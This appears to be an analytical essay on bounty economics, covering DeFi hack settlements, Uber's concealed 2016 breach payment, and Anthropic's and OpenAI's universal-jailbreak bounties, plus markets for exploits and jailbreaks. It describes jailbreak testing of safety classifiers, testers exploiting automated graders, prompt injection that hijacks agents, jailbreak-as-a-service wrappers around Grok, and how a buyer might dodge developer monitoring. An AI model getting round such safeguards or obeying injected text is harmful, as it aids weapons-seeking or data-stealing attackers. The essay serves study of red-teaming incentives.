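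Even as it stands, the ruling is narrower than that slogan. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge considered Mango's rules only when assessing Eisenberg's actions on Mango. He judged his trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market. An attacker who distorts prices elsewhere can't rely on the victim's code as a defence.

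Neither ground for the reversal involved the settlement, so the vote did not protect Eisenberg from prosecution. The arrest also led investigators to child sexual abuse material, and he received a four-year sentence for possessing it. In the inequality, d′ was therefore well above zero, and a careful thief who saw this case would be less willing to accept an offer. The ruling may have made people more willing to attack, at least where the protocol has no written terms. A protocol can easily fix that by stating that users must repay what they borrow.

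### The KyberSwap attacker's demands

An attacker can also make an offer, and can ask for things other than money. In November 2023, someone drained KyberSwap, a token exchange. KyberSwap offered a 10 per cent bounty and recovered $4.7 million, according to The Block's *Canadian charged with theft of $65 million worth of crypto*. The attacker then offered to return half of the stolen funds in exchange for control of the company behind KyberSwap, temporary control of the organisation through which token holders vote, all records of the company's structure and finances, and the company's assets.

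American prosecutors later charged Andean Medjedovic, a 22-year-old Canadian, with this attack and an earlier one on another protocol, Indexed Finance. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Charged in $65M Cryptocurrency Hacking Schemes* describes the proposal as a sham settlement. Four of the five charges, including attempted extortion, each carry up to 20 years in prison. He was still at large when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in February 2025, and no court has tested the allegations.

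According to the indictment, keeping the money was difficult too. Some platforms had blacklisted him, and in February 2024 he allegedly paid about $86,559 for help moving the funds off them. The person he paid was an undercover officer, according to The Record. If the account is accurate, the laundering costs that lower s can also raise d, because a thief who needs outside help has to trust strangers.

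Prosecutors charged the KyberSwap attacker's demand for half the money and the company as a separate crime, extortion. That charge gives attackers a reason to wait for the protocol to propose terms, as most attackers do. Eisenberg, by contrast, kept about 40 per cent of the money he took from Mango Markets under an agreement that the token holders had approved. The difference may lie partly in how the attackers presented their terms. In both cases, the victims were negotiating with someone who held their money and could refuse to return it.

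### Whether the deals encourage theft

If protocols reliably let thieves keep 10 per cent, some finders may decide to steal first and negotiate afterwards. Mitchell Amador of Immunefi raised this objection in 2025, saying that offering a bounty only after a hack could create a "race to the bottom", in which researchers who expect too little for reporting a flaw exploit it instead. Immunefi profits from bounties, but the incentive he describes is real.

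Whether a finder does better by reporting a flaw or stealing first depends mainly on the gap between the bounty and the share a thief can keep. Suppose that a finder could steal $10 million and is confident of being allowed to keep 10 per cent after returning the rest, but would still face a one-in-twenty chance of a penalty worth $10 million. Stealing and returning the money is then worth $1 million minus $500,000, or $500,000. A full 10 per cent bounty with a 90 per cent chance of payment is worth $900,000, so reporting is better. If a cap limits the bounty to $50,000, reporting is worth only $45,000, about $455,000 less than stealing first. The bounty would have to rise to about $556,000 to remove that advantage.

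The prospect of a deal encourages theft more among amateurs, who are the easiest thieves to bargain with, than among professionals. Someone who can launder 30 per cent of the money already expects to gain $2 million by keeping it, after allowing for the $1 million expected penalty, and has no use for a deal. Someone who can launder only 5 per cent expects $500,000, which is less than the penalty, and would not steal the money without the prospect of a deal. The offer makes theft worthwhile for this person, who might otherwise have reported the flaw.

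An attacker who already has the money can also set a higher fee than any honest finder could. A self-described white hat took $658,370 from EDE Finance in 2023, returned $420,170 and kept 36 per cent. Allbridge, another bridge, lost $573,000 that April and let its attacker keep about $108,000, or 19 per cent, as a "white hat bounty". A second attacker used the same technique and had not responded to Allbridge's appeal when CertiK described the case. Cashio lost $50 million to an attacker who chose which victims to repay, sending money back to those with less than $100,000 in their accounts.

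The usual reply is that a protocol's first duty after a theft is to its users. If it has lost $10 million, a deal can recover $9 million for them, while refusing would cost them all of it. Any future thefts the deal encourages would affect other protocols. Never paying might deter thefts if every protocol refused, but each would have a strong reason to pay once it was robbed. For the same reason, protocols can't easily extend SEAL's advice on rescue rewards to thieves by capping their offers at the size of their bounty. A team with a maximum bounty of $50,000 is unlikely to insist on that figure when a thief holds $10 million of its users' money.

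A protocol can raise its bounty before a theft happens. This narrows the gap between the rewards for reporting a flaw and exploiting it, and the protocol can still negotiate if a theft occurs. Brooks made a similar point about protocols with no bounty programme, where someone who knows of a flaw has no legitimate way to profit from it. But a larger bounty means paying more for honest reports, and many protocols have accepted the risk of theft instead.

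There is little direct evidence of how many people steal with a deal in mind. CertiK found that negotiated returns rose 54.5 per cent in 2023. Attackers may have learned to count on deals, but protocols had also learned from Euler to make offers, which could also explain the increase. Neither of the best-known attackers looks much like someone who stole to get a deal, since the Poly Network attacker refused the bounty and Euler's said they wanted to prove themselves. Attackers in smaller cases, who quickly accept the standard 10 per cent, are a better match, but they could also be ordinary thieves who discovered that the coins were hard to spend.

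### Uber's payment for a promise to delete

In all these cases, returning the money repairs most of the damage, and anyone can check on the blockchain that it has arrived. But someone who steals data can return it, or promise to delete it, and still keep a copy. Uber paid for such a promise in 2016.

In October that year, two hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub and found keys to its cloud storage. They copied records on about 57 million users, along with the names and licence numbers of some 600,000 drivers. On 14 November, they emailed Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and demanded a large payment to delete the data. Ten days earlier, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that was investigating Uber's security after a similar breach in 2014.

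Uber's bug bounty programme paid at most $10,000, and its rules did not allow finders to use information obtained with a cloud storage key. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor told the appeal court that Sullivan had to reinvent the policy, moving the case to a private programme with a maximum of $100,000. Uber paid the hackers that amount in bitcoin in December 2016, and in exchange they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from discussing the hack. The agreement falsely stated that they had taken no data. They first signed under false names, and Uber had them sign again in January 2017 after finding out who they were.

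The Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* adds that the same hackers later broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data. Uber's payment had kept them from the authorities' attention and left them free to repeat the crime. Uber's new management discovered the truth and disclosed the breach in November 2017. Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019.

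A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. He received three years' probation (Dissent, 2025, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). His crime was concealment, and the courts did not hold that paying the hackers was itself illegal, so a DeFi team that negotiates in public is in a very different position.

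On appeal, Sullivan argued that a company can decide who may enter its computers, and that Uber had approved the hackers' access afterwards through the agreement, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. McKeown (2025), writing for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, rejected this in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*. Under the law, permission must exist at the moment of access, so the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". The agreement also described the hack falsely, which counted against Sullivan's claim that he thought the agreement made everything lawful.

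In a footnote, McKeown warned that approval after the event could damage bug bounties in two ways. Hackers could take sensitive data, demand a ransom and insist that the company change its bounty terms to cover them. A company could also use the same power to withdraw permission it had already given an honest researcher, which would make the research a crime even though it was authorised at the time. Researchers who feared this might stop taking part.

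The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in November 2025, and Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to take it in March 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026), so the conviction stands. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a bounty programme can authorise access to protected computers in advance, because nobody claimed that Uber had given the hackers permission before they broke in.

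## Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, give testers permission before they attack, whereas Uber tried to give two hackers permission after they had broken in. Each company chooses who may attack its safeguards, supplies a list of harmful questions, and pays testers who get the model to answer all of them with one technique.

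Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. It was already paying some invited researchers for finding problems in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case in reporting that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. The new programme, described in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, covered safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards since then.

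| Date | Company | Top reward | What testers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | $15,000 | Unreleased safety classifiers |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demonstration | $20,000 | Classifiers for questions about chemical weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $25,000 | Newer unreleased classifiers |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | $35,000 | Later versions of the classifiers |
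| April 2026 | OpenAI | $25,000 | GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | $50,000 | GPT-5.5 until 27 July, and GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic's private rounds of August 2024 and May 2025 did not have to compete with other offers. Nobody can misuse a jailbreak of a system that isn't public yet, unless it also works on a public one, so V in the reporting inequality was close to zero. The bounties could only pay for more searching. That changed on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic (2025) moved its testers to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4, its latest model. From then on, other people might want a jailbreak that a tester found.

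### How Anthropic judges a claim

A DeFi protocol can measure the severity of a flaw by the money it exposes. Anthropic had to invent a measure, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes. First, a version of the company's model with no safety training answered each harmful question. A language model turned those answers into a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain, and another used the checklist to score the answers testers obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model with no safety training.

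The paper is named after the safety classifiers it tests, which Anthropic trains on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. For the first private test, 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Testers tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward for a report, up to $15,000, depended on how many of the questions it answered. For most of the test, testers could submit a report, find out which answers had passed and try once more.

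Testers submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and no tester passed on more than six even with all their reports combined. One report seemed to succeed on all ten, but it depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a defeat for the classifier, though the distinction would not have mattered to an attacker.

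Testers worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about their hours. The rest comes to about $19 an hour, or between $12 and $28 across the interval. Experienced security testers can probably earn more elsewhere, so many of them must have had another reason to take part or hoped to earn much more than average.

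Many of the best reports did well by exploiting the grading. Some answers picked up points just by being very long, and others responded to a harmless-looking version of the question. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than the unguarded model's. DeFi programmes avoid this problem because a finder has to show the theft working on a copy of the contract, but nobody can ask a tester to prove that a weapons recipe works.

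The choice of questions also affects which jailbreaks count as universal. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question, but only four passed the hardest. Since a universal jailbreak had to pass all ten, one unusually hard question could mean that a serious jailbreak counted only as a partial success.

Sharma and colleagues defend the emphasis on universal jailbreaks by noting that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. Their best tester got detailed answers to six out of ten questions, so they put an attacker's chance of a detailed answer at each step at 0.6. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They offer the model only as an illustration, and it is doubtful that the steps are independent. An attacker who gets six good answers can look for the other four in a textbook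 or try a second jailbreak. Partial jailbreaks are therefore worth a bounty, though probably a much smaller one than universal jailbreaks.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak its system in a week-long demonstration. Testers had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons in order. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats.

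Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first entrant passed all eight on the sixth day, and four had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last one. The other two passed without a technique that met the definition.

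Two different entrants won the advertised prizes. Anthropic then decided to pay the remaining two as well, adding $25,000 that it had never promised and bringing the total to $55,000. It gained nothing from this in the short run, but people deciding whether to take part in the next round will have noticed, and their estimate of q, the chance of getting paid, should have gone up.

Participants in the private test had spent more hours and found no universal jailbreak. One likely reason is that the prototype they tested was so strict that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic had since developed a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration probably used something close to it. Participants in the demonstration also got instant feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker could check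 an answer only by following it. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

The grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent of submissions. Most of the people affected had tried again.

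### What it means when nobody finds one

Anthropic has since rebuilt the classifiers several times and tested each version with bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. Each test had eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it succeeded on more than five, and as universal if it succeeded on all eight.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
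|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, with a cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with that much work, the test had about a 32 per cent chance of finding no universal jailbreak if the production version was no better than the oldest one in the table. The oldest version had yielded only four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, and at that rate 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average. The count of high-risk jailbreaks is a little more encouraging, since the old rate would have produced about four instead of one, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

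The two-stage version had a much longer test. By the same calculation, a system as weak as the oldest one would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through it without a universal jailbreak. On those figures, the two-stage version's clean result was the more convincing of the two. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in this version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

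The bounty had therefore missed something that skilled people could find. A result of zero puts an upper limit on how often this group of testers, at this level of pay, will find and report a universal jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence about attackers with better tools or more patience. For a system already in public use, it also does not count anyone who found a jailbreak and chose not to report it.

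Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 through more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before launching it in 2026, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The public demonstration had produced one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would find none about three times in four. The pre-launch testers were probably more skilled than the average member of the public, so the result is somewhat stronger evidence than that rate implies, but the test could not have ruled out a universal jailbreak.

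It also was not a claim that the model had no jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security vendor 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The vendor has an interest in finding many jailbreaks, but even by its count Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that when a researcher published examples of supposedly dangerous output, Anthropic replied that some of it had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was publicly available general information. There is no such dispute over a smart contract exploit, because it is clear whether the funds have moved.

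Repeated testing improved the safeguards. Reports on the oldest version showed that a classifier reading an answer without the question could miss disguised content, so Anthropic built one that reads both. High-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries fell by about half. The one universal jailbreak of the new design took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four earlier ones. However, the testers reported these figures themselves, and a single case is weak evidence.

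Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounty to reward more detailed answers. In the first private test, testers got the full amount for an answer with half the unguarded model's detail, so they had no financial reason to improve it. From the two-stage version onwards, each answer that reached 75 per cent of that detail added a 5 per cent bonus. The maximum rose to $35,000, and Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered only some of the questions.

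This steeper scale rewards testers for turning a partial jailbreak into a universal one. That is useful while the system is still in the laboratory but riskier once it is public, because a tester with a partial jailbreak has more reason to keep working on it before telling Anthropic. Hydra, the three-version smart contract, instead rewards early reports.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI had already run private campaigns on biological risks for its GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent models when it opened one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak could get all five of its biology questions answered. The jailbreak had to be a single prompt that worked in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI could also grant "smaller awards" for partial success at its discretion. Participants had to be vetted specialists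 and sign an NDA, as they do at Anthropic.

Requiring a single prompt makes claims easier to check, but it excludes some jailbreaks that would be just as dangerous. A technique that needed a long conversation, or different wording for each question, would apparently not have qualified, even though the extra work wouldn't deter an attacker.

On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. OpenAI now offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer specifies the first one found. That may mean it will pay several finders, but it doesn't promise to.

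Ordinary bounties also pay only the first finder, but they apply that rule to each flaw separately. If satya0x had reported one flaw in Wormhole and somebody else had reported another, both could have been paid. Under OpenAI's April rules, the whole prize went to the first universal jailbreak. A second tester with a completely different one could get only a discretionary award, even though OpenAI would have needed to know about both.

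### What a tester can expect to earn

Suppose ten testers each spend 100 hours on a bounty like OpenAI's in April, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak before the bounty closes. If the company paid $25,000 to everyone who found one, each tester would earn $2,500 on average, or $25 an hour.

If a company pays only the first finder, the chance that anybody wins is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and each tester's chance is a tenth of that. Expected pay falls to about $1,630, or $16 an hour. With 50 testers, somebody almost certainly wins, but each tester's expected pay falls further, to about $500 for 100 hours' work. Inviting more people under this rule gets the company more searching at first, but the best testers have the most reason to leave because they have other ways to earn money.

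Partial awards can make up some of the difference. If each tester has a 30 per cent chance of answering some but not all of the questions, and the company promises $2,000 for doing so, expected pay rises by $600. If the award is discretionary and testers expect the company to pay it half the time, it adds only $300. If the company then paid every such award, it would spend as much as if it had promised them, but testers would have decided how hard to work based on the lower figure.

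A short window hurts newcomers most. Suppose a tester with 100 hours spends the first 40 learning how the safeguards behave, which leaves 60 for useful searching. A tester who joins late and has only 50 hours would have 10 left, and their chance of success would drop from 10 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. If all ten testers were in this position, each could expect about $400 from a first-finder prize, or $8 an hour. OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5.5 bounty until 22 June, so someone who applied on the last day had at most five weeks before testing ended.

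Deadlines also create a problem for anyone who succeeds too late. A jailbreak found on 28 July earned nothing if it worked only on GPT-5.5, no matter how many people still used that model. Anthropic's May 2025 round lasted only about a week, although its testers could move to the next programme four days after the round closed.

OpenAI's changes in July should therefore help more than doubling the reward alone would. In the example, a first-finder prize of $50,000 is worth about $3,260 to each tester. If the company also pays everyone who succeeds, the prize is worth $5,000 to each tester, three times its value under the April rules. A continuing programme also lets testers use what they learned from one model on the next.

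If a company paid everyone, testers could share one jailbreak and each claim the full reward, and a tenth report of the same technique would teach the company very little. Paying only the first finder of each distinct technique would avoid both problems. The company would then have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which is harder than with software flaws, because two reports of the same flaw usually lead to the same line of code. Anthropic offers its rewards per report and asks for "novel" jailbreaks, so it presumably has to make this judgement already.

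### OpenAI's other bounties

OpenAI has two further programmes, and neither pays for ordinary jailbreaks. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public (OpenAI, 2026). This mainly covers AI agents, which can browse websites and use other software for their users. A typical case is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Getting a model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find does not count. OpenAI refers people with more serious jailbreaks to its private campaigns.

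The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn. Actual payments seem to have been much smaller. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the programme had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay suggests three possible explanations: OpenAI's products may be robust against such attacks, few people may know about the programme, or the company may be accepting very few reports. Without a count of rejected reports, it is impossible to choose between these explanations.

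The essay also objects to OpenAI's rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and an attacker who plants it on a busy website gets far more attempts than that. OpenAI has the rule because a model's output varies and a reviewer can't investigate every fluke. The programme's detailed terms do allow less reliable attacks if they have a high impact and the finder can show that the result was not a one-off. A fixed standard, such as five successes in 50 attempts, would separate flukes from real flaws just as well, and finders would know before submitting whether they had met it.

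People outside the private programmes will therefore find it hard to get paid by either company for a jailbreak, though they can apply to join. Anthropic also has a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons, but according to the essay, the company promised only to reply within seven days if a submission succeeded and did not mention a reward.

### Why a software flaw can earn more

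The security bounty pays far more. It covers flaws in OpenAI's own systems and products, such as one that would let an attacker into other people's accounts. OpenAI's *Bug bounty program* offered between $200 and $20,000 when it opened in 2023, and OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) raised the maximum to $100,000. In November 2026 OpenAI kept that maximum for exceptional flaws but added bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers that can bring the total to $172,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

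A finder can thus earn more than three times as much for an exceptional software flaw as for a jailbreak that would let a novice question the model freely about biological weapons. The gap is smaller for ordinary critical flaws, for which a finder can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. If bonuses raised that amount in the same proportion as the top reward, it would be about $51,600, almost the same as the biology bounty.

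OpenAI gave the best defence of the difference in 2023, when it left model safety out of the original bounty. It explained that safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A company that pays for a flaw in its login system can fix it permanently, but a jailbreak is one of an unknown number, and close variants may still work after the company blocks it. If hundreds more remain, buying one for $100,000 hardly changes an attacker's chances.

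Anyone who can break into user accounts can do harm straight away, while someone with a biology jailbreak still needs materials, a laboratory and some skill. Most people who find such a jailbreak also have no wish to hurt anybody. The worst outcome of an unreported jailbreak is far worse than that of an unreported account vulnerability, but the average harm could well be smaller.

The argument about fixing depends on jailbreaks being plentiful, which is becoming less true of the best-protected models. Testers sent the production version of Anthropic's classifiers 198,000 queries and found one high-risk jailbreak. As safeguards improve and universal jailbreaks become rarer, each report removes a larger share of what an attacker could find and is worth more to the developer, which weakens OpenAI's reason for paying less. Anthropic's redesign also shows that developers can fix a whole class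 of jailbreaks, although it took a new classifier and another round of testing.

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI would suffer much of the damage from a break-in, through lost customers, lawsuits and stolen research, while most victims of a biological attack would have no connection with the company. A developer that set rewards by its own expected losses would pay too little for biology jailbreaks. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it sets them this way, but every developer has an incentive to. Protocols have a similar problem, since most of the money in their contracts belongs to depositors, but a protocol that loses its users' deposits often doesn't survive.

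OpenAI's security bounty also handles reward increases better. When OpenAI raised the rewards in November, it applied the new scale to reports still awaiting a decision and promised to make up the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days, so people who had reported promptly did not lose out. The July announcement for the biology bounty has no such provision. A tester who found a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in May and reported it at once was due $25,000, while one who waited until 9 July could claim $50,000 if nobody else had claimed it first. After several increases at both companies, testers have some reason to expect another, and a promise of back pay would remove the temptation to wait for it.

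## Who else wants a jailbreak: brokers, criminals, contests and the public

A software company is often not the best customer for the most valuable flaws in its own products, but a tester who holds back a jailbreak until OpenAI raises its reward is assuming that OpenAI still will be. Brokers buy flaws in phones, browsers and servers, keep them secret and resell them, mostly to governments. Their published prices run to millions of dollars, so they are the natural starting point for estimating V, the value of the finder's alternative to reporting.

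### What brokers offer for software flaws

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, publishes one of the most detailed price lists. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* compares that list, as of early 2026, with the prizes at Pwn2Own, the company's own hacking contest, which reports flaws to the products' makers. Apple also pays for flaws in its phones and has doubled its top reward to $2 million.

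| Flaw | Crowdfense's offer | Payment when the maker gets the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of an iPhone with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million | Up to $2 million from Apple |
| Full control through the Chrome browser on a desktop | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 at Pwn2Own |
| Control of a home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 at Pwn2Own |

According to Trend Micro, brokers pay 20 to 40 times the contest prize for phone flaws. For iPhone flaws, they pay only 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's own bounty, so Apple offers a much better honest alternative to selling to a broker than the contests do.

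Brokers pay for secrecy because once Apple learns of a flaw, it can fix it, and the broker's customers lose what they bought. Fortune (2016) reported that one broker, Exodus Intelligence, offered a possible quarterly bonus to sellers who kept quiet. Crowdfense's 2024 announcement asks for "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities" (quoted in Security Affairs).

The price of a flaw therefore doesn't always reflect the harm it can do. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for control of a Cisco or Fortinet network device, although attackers have used a single flaw of this kind against hundreds of victims. Trend Micro considers such flaws badly underpriced. Phone flaws cost far more, even though ForkLog notes that they now stay usable for less time because Apple and Google issue updates faster. Crowdfense's top offer still rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's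 *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The most likely reason is that good phone exploits have become very hard to find.

The highest published offer comes from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Kovacs reported that it raised its maximum from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023 and described the end user as "a non-NATO country". But a published offer does not oblige anyone to pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price claims by the quality of the evidence and puts brokers' lists well below invoices and government statements. One of its better-supported figures is the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth received for unlocking an iPhone after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California.

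A person who sells exploits to a broker can receive much less than the promised price. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components that the firm had meant to sell only to the US government and its allies. According to the US Department of Justice, a Russian broker agreed to contracts worth up to $4 million for them, but Williams received $1.3 million. The department said when he pleaded guilty that the contracts provided for an initial payment and further payments for continuing support. Paying in instalments lowers s, the share of the price that a seller can count on, and gives the seller a reason to stay silent.

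A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The US government also imposed sanctions on Operation Zero on 24 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. MeriTalk reports that the broker had acquired at least eight tools made exclusively for the government, evidently the ones Williams stole. An American who sells a flaw to Operation Zero now risks breaking sanctions law, even if they found it themselves.

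### Jailbreaks for sale

People sell jailbreaks, but the trade looks small and cheap, and the evidence is poor. None of the broker prices that Trend Micro collected is for a jailbreak. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes what the company, which monitors criminal forums, saw in June 2026. One forum member wrote that low-cost jailbreaks were on sale through Telegram, a messaging service. A seller there claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Claude Fable 5, then about a week old. It calls the jailbreaks "alleged", and the seller may not have had any that worked.

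Other sellers offer access to a model that already ignores its limits. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) describes two examples found by the security company Cato Networks. One appeared on a criminal forum in February 2025 and passed customers' requests to xAI's model Grok, along with instructions meant to get past its restrictions. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The advertised price was 60 euros a month. At that rate, a seller would need between 700 and 800 monthly payments to match OpenAI's $50,000 biology bounty, before costs.

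These services are for cybercrime, so their prices are a poor guide to what someone might pay for a universal jailbreak in biology. ZeroFox describes no offer or sale of one. That is only weak evidence that nobody is buying, because a state or a terrorist group would have little reason to shop on a forum that security companies watch.

Dangerous groups want jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. They add that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Boko Haram seems to be teaching its members to make their own jailbreaks, which would reduce its need to buy them.

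### Anthropic's argument about secret sales

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic has recognised that a lack of legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks could push a malicious finder towards the black market. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) said the company hoped its bounty would bring in jailbreaks that might otherwise be "unreported, sold, or otherwise shared". Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) conceded that the bounty might lose its effect if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, then between $1,500 and $26,000.

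The company hired outside firms to look for black markets and reports of sales. If it learned of a change that seriously weakened its safety case, a named officer would have to investigate and act within 30 days. One possible response was to raise the rewards.

Anthropic nevertheless thought that somebody planning to build a weapon was unlikely to buy a secret universal jailbreak. Someone would have to find it well before the bounty hunters, other researchers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. The seller would have to sell only to buyers who would keep it secret, and the would-be attacker would have to be one of those few and accept the extra risk of getting caught.

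The need for discreet buyers is an obstacle for anyone selling a jailbreak. If each buyer has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the jailbreak or letting it leak, it stays secret 95 per cent of the time with one buyer, but only 36 per cent of the time with twenty. A seller can either charge many customers a little and probably lose the product quickly, or find one rich customer and convince them that there are no others.

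Part of the argument assumes that buyers can claim the bounty themselves. Anthropic's programme is open only to testers it has accepted, so most people who buy a jailbreak on a criminal forum could not claim the bounty. If a developer paid anyone who handed over a working jailbreak, even one they had bought, every customer would be a greater risk to the seller.

### What a buyer would get

A developer can stop a jailbreak from working after someone has bought it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everybody at once, without waiting for users to install an update as a phone maker must. Anthropic says it can often deal with a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, though an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. It tested the quick method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing. After it trained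 a classifier on variations of the first half, the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. However, mistaken refusals on one set of difficult science questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

Using a jailbreak also exposes it, because the user sends it to the developer with every question. A phone's maker, by contrast, can't watch the device that a spy attacks with an exploit. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of questions over weeks or months. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing and blocking the jailbreak, a buyer has about a 5 per cent chance of using it for 60 days without interruption. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, the buyer's chance rises to 55 per cent. The resale value therefore depends heavily on how well the developer monitors its traffic. A buyer could reduce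 the risk of being blocked by asking everything in the first few days and working from the answers, and Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely that is.

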